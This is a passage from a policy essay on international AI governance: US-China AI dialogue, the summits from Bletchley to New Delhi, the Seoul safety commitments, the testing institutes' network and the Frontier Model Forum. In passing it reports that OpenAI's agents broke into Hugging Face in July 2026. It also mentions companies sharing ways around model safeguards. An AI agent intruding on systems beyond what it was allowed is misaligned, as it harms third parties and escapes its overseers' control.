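Kratsios's most specific worry is that international dialogue might "drift" into governance. Internet history gives him some grounds for this, since reformers cited "enhanced cooperation" for more than a decade after Tunis, but they never got the council they wanted. On that record, a government that withholds its consent can attend talks for twenty years and lose nothing. The administration may have partly accepted this, because it stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue in 2025 but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak at the first session in Geneva.

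### The same defence without an ICANN

In 2005, American officials defended a system led by the private sector and warned that a government takeover would damage it. Their successors make much the same argument about AI, but cite growth instead of stability. In both disputes, the existing arrangement suited American companies. TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範*, citing Reuters, noted that the American position at the G20 largely matched that of the leading AI companies, nearly all of them American, which want less regulation or a hand in writing it.

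The main difference is that the United States had an institution to offer critics of its control over the root zone. In 2005 it could point them to ICANN, where they could take their complaints even if they thought it inadequate. When the United States wanted to give up its role in 2014, it also had an existing community to hand the job to.

For AI, the administration offers other countries access to American technology. They may buy it or join Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. But buyers have no vote on export controls and no way to appeal an embargo. CSIS read Kratsios's speech as rejecting even voluntary compacts, not only UN rule-making. The United States, once the chief sponsor of multistakeholder bodies, has not proposed a global one for AI.

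This makes an acceptable successor, the second half of the prediction, harder to find than it was for the root zone. A future administration that wanted to share control could do so only with a Chinese-led organisation, the companies themselves, or the UN, which Washington distrusts.

### Talking to Beijing

While it rejected global bodies, the Trump administration opened talks with China, the one government that could match it in AI. The Biden administration had tried this once, in May 2024, and it went badly. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as a way to steady relations, rather like the old climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for security risks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), former US official Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because nobody had aligned the agendas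 beforehand.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again at an official AI dialogue, after two years without one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found that gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving advanced systems. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing the lead in AI, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries at a conference in July. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two presidents had agreed to talk two months before the conference.

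This time officials did some of the groundwork. In New York in September, Bessent proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump still said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him at the White House, said that AI must always remain under human control.

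The visit ended with the two countries agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the subject. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government wrote "AI".

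Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than the name. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to call Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face. The second prediction suggests that the two governments will argue about this when the first awkward case arrives.

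### What was written down in Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

China's published account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account contains no military pledge and attributes the remark to Xi alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

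It may still have some value, since two leaders who have said this in private could find it easier to restrain their armed forces later. But they give up little by saying it, because few commanders want to lose control of their own weapons, and neither country could easily tell whether a human had approved the other's attack. In Fearon's account of bargaining, governments that don't expect to detect cheating sign vague agreements, and this one is even vaguer because nobody signed it.

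On the day of the meeting, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added, "So we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to press pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He acknowledged more of the dangers than Kratsios had a year earlier, but he conceded nothing about who should deal with them.

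Little that happened in the autumn contradicts the third prediction. The United States agreed to talk, to pass on warnings and to keep humans in charge of its own forces, but it accepted no outside limit on its companies and tightened its control over chips.

### What could make refusal expensive?

The prediction is useful only if observers judge how much keeping control harms the United States before it gives any up. In late 2026 that harm looks small, since losing the vote on the Scientific Panel had no obvious consequences. Three developments could change this.

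The first is a serious incident. Snowden's disclosures helped turn the engineers who ran the network against the American role, and something similar happened in September 2026. The day after Trump denounced the "globalist scheme", the heads of two leading American developers asked the Security Council for shared rules. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone", said Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its development before and would again.

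The parallel has limits. In 2013 the engineers asked the US government to give up a power that most American companies could do without. Amodei and Altman were asking for rules that would bind their own industry, and Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could meet such rules most easily. Other American technology leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, disagree with them. The White House also chose to respond to the incidents of 2026 with a line to Beijing rather than back a global alert system. A worse accident might lead to another bilateral response, and if a Chinese system caused it, Washington would probably tighten its controls.

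Pressure from allies is the second possibility, and there is little sign of it. In 2005 the European Union proposed an alternative before retreating, but in June 2026 the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. So did El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the UN's Global Dialogue, and Costa Rica, which had helped to negotiate the resolution that created it. Governments can evidently support both Pax Silica and the Dialogue, and those that want American chips have a reason not to challenge the US. An embargo on models could change their minds if it cut them off from systems they relied on. That would resemble the .xxx affair, but with much more at stake.

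Losing the lead is the third, and its effect is the hardest to predict. Chip controls matter less if China can make its own chips, and Asia Times reports a consensus in China that each new curb pushes its companies towards self-sufficiency. A smaller American lead would also make mutual limits more attractive, because the United States would have more to fear from Chinese systems. Krasner found that states agreed on rules more readily when power was more even. But a government that feels its lead slipping may prefer to speed up. Bessent said that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and on that view any agreement that slowed American laboratories would itself be dangerous. If China pulled ahead, it would have more to lose from the UN governance it has long supported, and that support would be properly tested for the first time.

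### Two governments or all of them?

A US-China agreement could make the wider bodies irrelevant. Suppose, in the earlier bargaining example, that a bilateral deal already gave the dominant state and its rival a benefit of 1 each. The council would then have to offer each of them more than 1, and the bloc of other countries would have to make up the difference. The Americans seem to want to keep the bilateral and wider tracks apart. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the September deal came out, Kratsios repeated that dialogue must not become "a globalist scheme of control". The UN's track is also fragile, since participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Global Dialogue has a mandate to convene only once more.

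Countries outside the deal would have reason to object. Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If two powers agreed on which systems were too dangerous to share, they could easily end up denying technology to other countries, whatever they intended.

David Edelman, another former official in the Brookings discussion, makes a good case for the other side. He has taken part for seven years in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. He thinks the two governments do not trust each other but talk out of mutual interest, and that both fear terrorists using AI for biological weapons or hacking. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, also found potential common ground between the two countries.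 Edelman expects US-China talks to stay at the forefront of global governance because these two countries have the most to gain or lose. He doubts that one international agency could oversee AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear power, because no state has a monopoly on AI and an intergovernmental body usually leaves out the companies that build it.

The two tracks also cover different subjects. The General Assembly barred its Panel and Dialogue from military AI, which Bessent says the presidents discussed in Shenzhen. If the United States and China agreed on what counts as an incident, other governments could adopt their definition. Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva for common ways to report incidents would have a much better chance if the two leading AI powers already shared one. Everybody gains from a shared reporting format, but such an agreement would do much less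 for any body that hoped to inspect developers, since neither power has offered to accept inspection, even from the other.

Bilateral talks are vulnerable too, because they depend on the rest of the relationship. They stopped for two years after 2024, while the Internet Governance Forum has met every year through much worse quarrels. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt whether the present goodwill will survive the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The United States has already urged G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

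## Who has a say in AI summits, safety institutes and company forums?

While the UN tried to include every country and the two leading AI powers talked to each other, smaller groups did much of the practical work on AI safety. Governments have held four summits, ten members run a network of institutes that test models, and six American companies exchange warnings through a forum. Each group leaves out most of the world, so critics question its right to act.

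"Legitimate" has two meanings in that argument. A body can be legitimate because the people it affects had a fair part in its decisions, or because it gets good results, regardless of who took part. Political scientists such as Scharpf separate the two because a body can have one without the other. The Internet Governance Forum has plenty of participation and few measurable results. Small bodies instead count on people accepting a limited membership if the work is good. The fourth prediction was that disputes about advisory bodies would shift to membership, and the fifth was that technical coordination would work where compliance benefits everyone.

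### Four summits

The government hosting an AI summit chooses the guests and leads the drafting of a declaration. Each of the other governments then decides whether to sign.

| Summit | Who came | Did the US and China sign? | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A small group, mostly rich countries and technology companies | Both did | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Much the same | Only the US | One aim, beside innovation and inclusivity |
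| Paris, February 2025 | More civil society, mostly American and European | Only China | Behind investment and growth |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Tens of thousands, from every region | Both did | A general principle |

Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 British and international organisations and experts, including trade unions, protested in an open letter that it shut out the people most affected by AI. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) judged that OECD governments and technology companies were "conspicuously overrepresented" at the first two summits, and that only New Delhi drew a globally representative crowd. Two of the three work for the Global Network Initiative, which campaigns for wider participation, but the guest lists largely support their judgment.

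Outsiders' arguments about membership fit the fourth prediction, and later hosts responded by inviting more people. Governments that already had a seat argued about the subject of the summits instead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that China did not sign at Seoul but signed in Paris. Britain, which had started the summit series, and the United States refused to sign in Paris. The United States objected to regulation, not to the guest list.

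The focus of the summits changed a good deal between Bletchley and Paris. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. By Paris, the hosts had renamed the event an "action" summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that people who work on AI safety had expected governments to respect what Bletchley began, and had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

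Safety had already slipped down the agenda in Paris, when most participants still came from America and Europe, so wider membership is unlikely to have caused the decline. But it could make the decline harder to reverse. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If the same holds for summits, inviting more governments would push safety down the agenda, and inviting more campaigners and researchers would push it up.

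The New Delhi summit had the widest participation and the weakest text on safety. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted its declaration, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It was non-binding, and Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public. Leading developers also voluntarily promised there to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Both promises are useful, but they cost the companies little, and better performance in Hindi or Swahili also wins customers. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names about a dozen of the firms, several Indian and none Chinese.

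Mark Brakel, a campaigner on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more hopeful and thought any commitments at all were a good sign. Some policymakers felt the event was more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. It was a commercial success, and an Indian minister expected $200 billion of investment within two years.

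Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, safe use of AI and prosperity. The government expects the main event to cost about six million francs and has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political results. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants developing countries' participation to be a main topic, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported in July.

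Some Swiss politicians want more. Writing in the column *Parldigi direkt*, the Green member of parliament Andrey (2026) asked for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and systemically important banks, and for independent testing, since developers now largely examine their own models. Members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion calling for this level of ambition and matching funds, and the government supports it. The larger powers may not sign such an agreement, and the first prediction implies that a meeting that needs their signatures will produce only a declaration.

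### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises of the summit series came from companies at Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By February 2025 the total had reached 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", during training. Before the Paris summit, it would publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and what it would do if a model came near them. If it could not bring the risk back below a threshold, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The companies also promised to assign staff and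 money to this work and to be open about their progress.

Nobody at Seoul gave any official the job of checking. Three non-profit groups ended up doing it:

- In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.
- By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a group that tests AI systems, showed frameworks from 12 of the 20. Six had published none, and IBM and Samsung had published something short of what they promised.
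- In June 2026, two of those six, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta and xAI had by then published theirs.

Counted this way, a majority of companies kept their promise to publish a document, some of them late. Holding back a model is harder, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

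Freshfields, a law firm, summarises the Seoul thresholds as those that each company itself considers intolerable, so a company whose model is about to cross its threshold can change that threshold without breaking any promise. The reviewers also complained that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

These reviewers are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its fears. Their grades, which ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for Mistral, are opinions. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Whether the company follows it is less subjective than a grade but harder to check, and the institute's evidence that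 Anthropic had largely put its framework into practice was Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

An earlier set of promises had the same weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each from 16 companies, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 per cent. Because the study counted only public evidence, a low score may mean secrecy rather than neglect, particularly on security. The paper's main criticism is this lack of public information, as the White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

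Zhipu was the only Chinese firm to sign at the Seoul summit itself. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but none of the three had published a framework by late 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the strongest Chinese developers, never signed. Yet Chinese developers made a separate set of promises at home, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. Both cover testing for severe threats, openness about what models can do, and internal safety structures. Chinese firms could evidently accept the content without joining the group.

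### The institutes' network

Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link such bodies in a network, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members, Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members. The members decide what the network does, while companies and campaigners may attend events as guests.

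The network quickly started joint tests. In the first, which it described at the launch, institutes ran the same kinds of evaluation on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in method changed the results. Anyone comparing a British score with an American one therefore had to know exactly how each team had worked. A second exercise, in early 2025, covered two models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the verdicts of AI systems used as graders. A third exercise, that summer, tested AI agents.

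In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI's development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft that called the change a "re-focus". The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

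The new name is less of a retreat than it sounds, since the old network already did mostly measurement. The change probably helped to keep the United States in. But measurement is a narrower job than safety, and it gives the network less reason to say what anybody should do about a dangerous result.

In February 2026 the members announced that they had agreed on principles for evaluations, such as stating the objective clearly and making results reproducible, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They left open how to test whole systems rather than models alone, and how much evaluators should disclose. That summer they met again in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).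 The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, keeping scores comparable, keeping proper logs, and getting a model to perform at its best. The members will turn to agents next.

Individual members have taken up the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that would help an attacker, such as test data on biological weapons. Singapore's institute wrote about how to build realistic tests of complete systems. The work is slow and specialised, and none of the governments involved seems to have thought it worth disputing.

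### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, is smaller still. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024, and it still had six members in June 2026, when its director, Chris Meserole, named them in testimony at a cybersecurity hearing. Members fund the Forum through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to its page *Our mission*. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, that it already has safety procedures that may delay a release, and that it will contribute money for at least three years. xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers are non-members.

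The forum has paid for safety research through a grant fund and published technical reports on safety frameworks. Its most distinctive product is an agreement, announced in March 2025, to exchange information on flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and worrying capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks. The agreement took some legal work to set up because competitors who swap information risk breaking antitrust law. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the forum reported that member firms had "successfully shared" all three kinds of information and that this had helped them make their models safer.

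Outsiders cannot check what the forum's members share with one another, and the Future of Life Institute noted that the forum did not say which firms had shared what. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published list of ways around safeguards would help people break them, but the forum could publish the number of reports exchanged, or the time members took to fix a flaw, without helping attackers. Not all members promise to tell governments about serious incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of one, although a California law now requires the largest developers to report critical incidents within 15 days.

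The forum's six members were also the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study, but this may reflect selection rather than any effect of membership, because the forum admits only companies that already document their safety work. The companies that most need advice on safety are the least likely to qualify. Hugging Face is not a member, although OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026 and a warning would presumably have helped. The forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside it, beginning with other frontier developers.

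### A club of the rich, or of the companies?

The case for small groups rests on speed, expertise and access. Six months after Bletchley, 16 companies had made specific promises, and the institutes produced agreed guidance in less than two years. The UN's working groups on enhanced cooperation produced nothing in five years. Testing advanced models takes specialists and computing power that few governments have, and testers also benefit from seeing a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. No UN body has anything comparable, and developers would be unlikely to give an unreleased model to 193 governments.

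Those agreements, however, are between companies and one government, and they give the other nine members of the network no access. The executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of its own scheme for early access and gave the institute's parent agency only a consulting role. Small groups offer access on terms that the companies and their home government can change.

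The charge of company capture has some force too. Firms wrote their own thresholds after Seoul and run their own forum. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation and infrastructure, and a new UN-backed commission on AI for development includes both chief executives and heads of state. But including executives is different from letting them decide. Governments need to hear from the people who build the systems, and this becomes a problem only when nobody present can contradict them. The institutes could do that because they have their own test results.

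Mistral, an AI company itself, makes a sharper version of the charge. Responding to its failing grade, it told Axios that outsiders can examine its open models, and that it is risky for a few firms to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. That is a fair criticism of the Frontier Model Forum, but a poor excuse for not publishing the safety framework Mistral promised, which would not require it to close its models.

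The summits have largely answered the complaint that these bodies are a rich countries' club, but the safety institutes and company forums have not. None of the three kinds of AI body gives campaigners or academics a vote on anything. ICANN, by contrast, made non-commercial users one of the seven groups that elected members when it set up its council on domain name policy in 1999. Business interests easily outnumbered them, but they had votes from the beginning. Campaigners and academics have influenced the AI bodies mainly from outside, by unofficially checking whether promises made without them are kept.

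The vote also gave campaigners and academics long experience of the institution that they could use when they helped write the plan that replaced American oversight. If a government or group of companies wanted to give up control over some part of AI safety, neither the institutes' network nor the forum could claim to represent the people affected.

The small bodies only partly support the fourth prediction. Outside critics have attacked the membership of the forum and the summits. The network's membership was equally narrow, but it changed its name and purpose without adding any members. Governments that agree on who belongs to a body, as they apparently did in the network, can still disagree about its purpose.

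### Who gains by complying?

The institutes' guidance is nearly as self-enforcing for people who test models as common standards are on the internet. An evaluator who uses a private method gets scores that nobody can compare with anyone else's, which is roughly what the first joint exercise found. All the institutes gain by agreeing, and none gains by secretly departing from the agreement. They have kept agreeing through a change of American policy and a change of name, which is good evidence for the fifth prediction.

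Developers have less reason to comply, since their models work whether or not anybody tests them. Under the Seoul commitments, developers were asked to make sacrifices that their rivals might not make. Most firms did the easier part and published a document, while the leaders loosened their promises to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they support the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said much the same, but only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everybody could verify. These companies haven't refused to cooperate, but they see no value in the promise without a way to catch cheats, which closely matches Fearon's enforcement problem.

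The forum's information-sharing falls somewhere between the two. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so every member gains from hearing about it. But a member can learn from the others while sharing little, and its rivals would find it hard to tell. The arrangement should therefore work best for common threats, such as criminals and spies, and worst for news that would embarrass the company reporting it. The forum has not published enough detail to test this.

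Outside pressure could give developers some of the missing incentive. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Large customers might also insist on independent tests, as buyers of electrical goods do. In either case, the law or the buyer makes the developer comply, and the network only supplies the measurements.

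In its contribution to the network's open questions, France's institute advised evaluators short of time and money to first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The network would have trouble answering that about its own work. The European Union offers a partial answer, because a test there might show that a developer had broken its legal duties. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, a company could still release a model after an alarming test result.

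## How could an AI safety body be designed to avoid these deadlocks?

The first researchers to design international AI institutions mostly modelled them on existing organisations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined four: a commission to establish what experts agree on, like the UN's climate panel; an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency; a partnership to spread access to advanced AI; and a joint research project on safety. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) counted 49 proposals and left open whether such a body should decide by consensus or majority. The UN's Scientific Panel now resembles the commission, but no worldwide body checks developers' compliance.

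More recent proposals differ most over who should start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work on AI much more capable than people. Under Robinson's 2025 plan, as summarised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UN would convene an international agency by 2028, after talks between the same two powers. Neither power had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to begin talks on a risk management framework. The elements he listed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include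 common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models.

Any of these could stall as the internet talks did. Founders would face seven choices that affect the odds.

### Give it one job

The working groups on enhanced cooperation had to cover all of international internet policy, so members always had another grievance to raise. Talks on a single subject did better. The United States gave up its check on changes to the list of top-level domains, and governments that distrusted each other finished a cybercrime treaty. When a body has one job, its founders risk less by joining, and outsiders can tell whether it is doing it.

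But narrow bodies can work against each other. Cihon and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to amend it. Having many small bodies also costs poorer countries more, because they have to send people to every meeting.

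The larger drawback is that a body with one job has little to trade. Participants in Barbados asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A body that only tests models or only collects reports could not offer such pools in return for support on safety.

### Define the terms first

Governments at Tunis left "enhanced cooperation" undefined, and the United States and China may be repeating the mistake with "serious incidents." Their planned alert channel is for such incidents involving each country's superintelligence models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

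*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the practical effects of loose or badly chosen terms. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well where harm built up gradually.

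Gomez and colleagues found bigger gaps in existing law. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a developer that detects the theft usually cannot see what the thief does with the model. The World Health Organization avoids this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of a few listed diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The researchers chose both the criteria and the cases, so their test is better evidence of flaws in the laws than of the merits of their own scheme.

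Negotiators often leave terms vague because they disagree, so founders who insist on exact definitions may start the body years later, or never. Definitions also go out of date, especially quickly in AI. Founders can put them in an annex that members may change without reopening the whole text, but then they need a rule for changing it.

### Allow a way past the veto

The second working group decided by consensus, so a few objectors could block a list of recommendations that most speakers supported. The members then could not agree on how to record their disagreement. An AI safety body therefore needs to put the right to publish a minority view in its rules before the first dispute, when nobody knows who will be in the minority.

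Allowing decisions by supermajority goes further. In the cybercrime talks, the possibility of a two-thirds vote gave each camp a reason to stay and seek support. But in Dubai in 2012, the majority adopted its treaty and the losing side refused to sign. Voting suits decisions that outvoted governments can accept, such as changing a technical list or publishing a report. It works poorly for imposing new duties on states that can leave.

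Scher and colleagues instead propose that an executive council, at first just the United States and China, govern their agreement, and they want few parties to be needed to change it. This would be quick, but it would give two governments that distrust each other a veto each, and everyone else would have no vote on amendments.

### Start small and let others in

The usual evidence that small groups reach agreement faster comes from tariff talks. Cihon and colleagues compare a 1947 round, in which 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent, with one that began in 1986, in which 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. The later round also covered services and patents, so the number of parties explains only part of the extra time.

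The Paris Call is a more recent example. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments on the first day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, lists nine, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and Macron counted 18 leaders by the Barbados summit. The text was still changing too, since the Dutch copy includes "verification" among the urgent priorities and the Canadian one does not. But governments can easily sign a text that demands little of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking teeth, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk.

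Latecomers may also refuse rules they had no part in writing, as India did with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at the summit that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. Founders can reduce this resentment by letting new members reopen some of the rules, though they give up some of the speed they gained. Founders also risk facing a rival organisation, and China has already proposed one for AI.

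### Make somebody answer

Nobody has to act on the Internet Governance Forum's summaries, and no government has to reply to the Scientific Panel's findings. A founding text could keep the open discussion but require those a finding concerns to state publicly, by a set date, what they will do about it or why they will do nothing. Governments would give up no authority, because they could still refuse to act.

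The evidence that a duty to answer works is indirect. Pielemeier and colleagues admire WSIS's openness but fault its lack of accountability, and they want the AI Dialogue to track the commitments that people make there. McCarthy (2022), in *Revitalising Global Internet Governance*, proposed an independent body to review the internet organisations' significant decisions and actions. The main objection is that a duty to answer could add to an existing backlog. McCarthy himself reported that those organisations had already been through dozens of reviews and were struggling with hundreds of recommendations. The duty could also produce replies that commit nobody to anything, and it would burden small ministries most. The body would have to issue few findings and choose them well.

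### Publish the rules for seats, and pay for them

Attendance at the Internet Governance Forum depends heavily on where it meets, and governments excluded everyone else from the final WSIS review talks in 2025. An AI safety body could publish its selection rules, which would settle who gets in before anyone knows which way a decision will go. The Scientific Panel had such rules, and the General Assembly approved all its members in one vote.

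Rules alone will not enable people to attend meetings if they cannot afford to travel. McCarthy found that internet bodies worked overwhelmingly in English, that small groups of like-minded insiders could resist change, and that some official representatives travelled at an organisation's expense while others did not. Outside groups, including Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, helped campaigners from developing countries attend the Geneva dialogue. A regular travel budget would be more dependable, and the Internet Governance Forum's modest spending on travel suggests that it need not be large.

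A group with a seat but no vote can lend legitimacy to decisions it could not change, and companies can prepare for meetings far better than charities can. Every additional group also slows the work. Governments that want only states to take part, as Russia and Cuba did in the internet talks, may stay away.

### Set a date that hurts somebody

Talks on enhanced cooperation could fail repeatedly because failure had no consequences. But the American contract with ICANN would end on a known date, and the US government's power would end with it. Cihon and colleagues also favour sunset clauses, under which an arrangement ends unless its members renew it, because a central body that survives without achieving anything can block better ones.

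An expiry date can easily backfire because it helps whoever would miss the body least. A government that dislikes the body only has to wait. A deadline without consequences is no better. Guterres wants his framework within a year, but governments lose nothing if they miss the date. Founders therefore have to make sure that the party that gains from delay is the one worse off when time runs out.

Macron suggested in Barbados that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Companies that stayed out would then lose substantial sales, at least where the market is large. The requirement would also invite retaliation from Washington. Even a well-chosen end date has a drawback, because staff must spend part of every term lobbying for the next one.

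### An office for incidents

Incident reporting is a good test of the seven choices together. Guterres wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Paris signatories also want to share information, but they promised only to explore whether a joint mechanism "would help, and what its scope could be". If the 18 governments that had signed by the Barbados summit founded an office for incident reporting, its founding text might provide the following.

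| Provision | What the founding text would provide |
|---|---|
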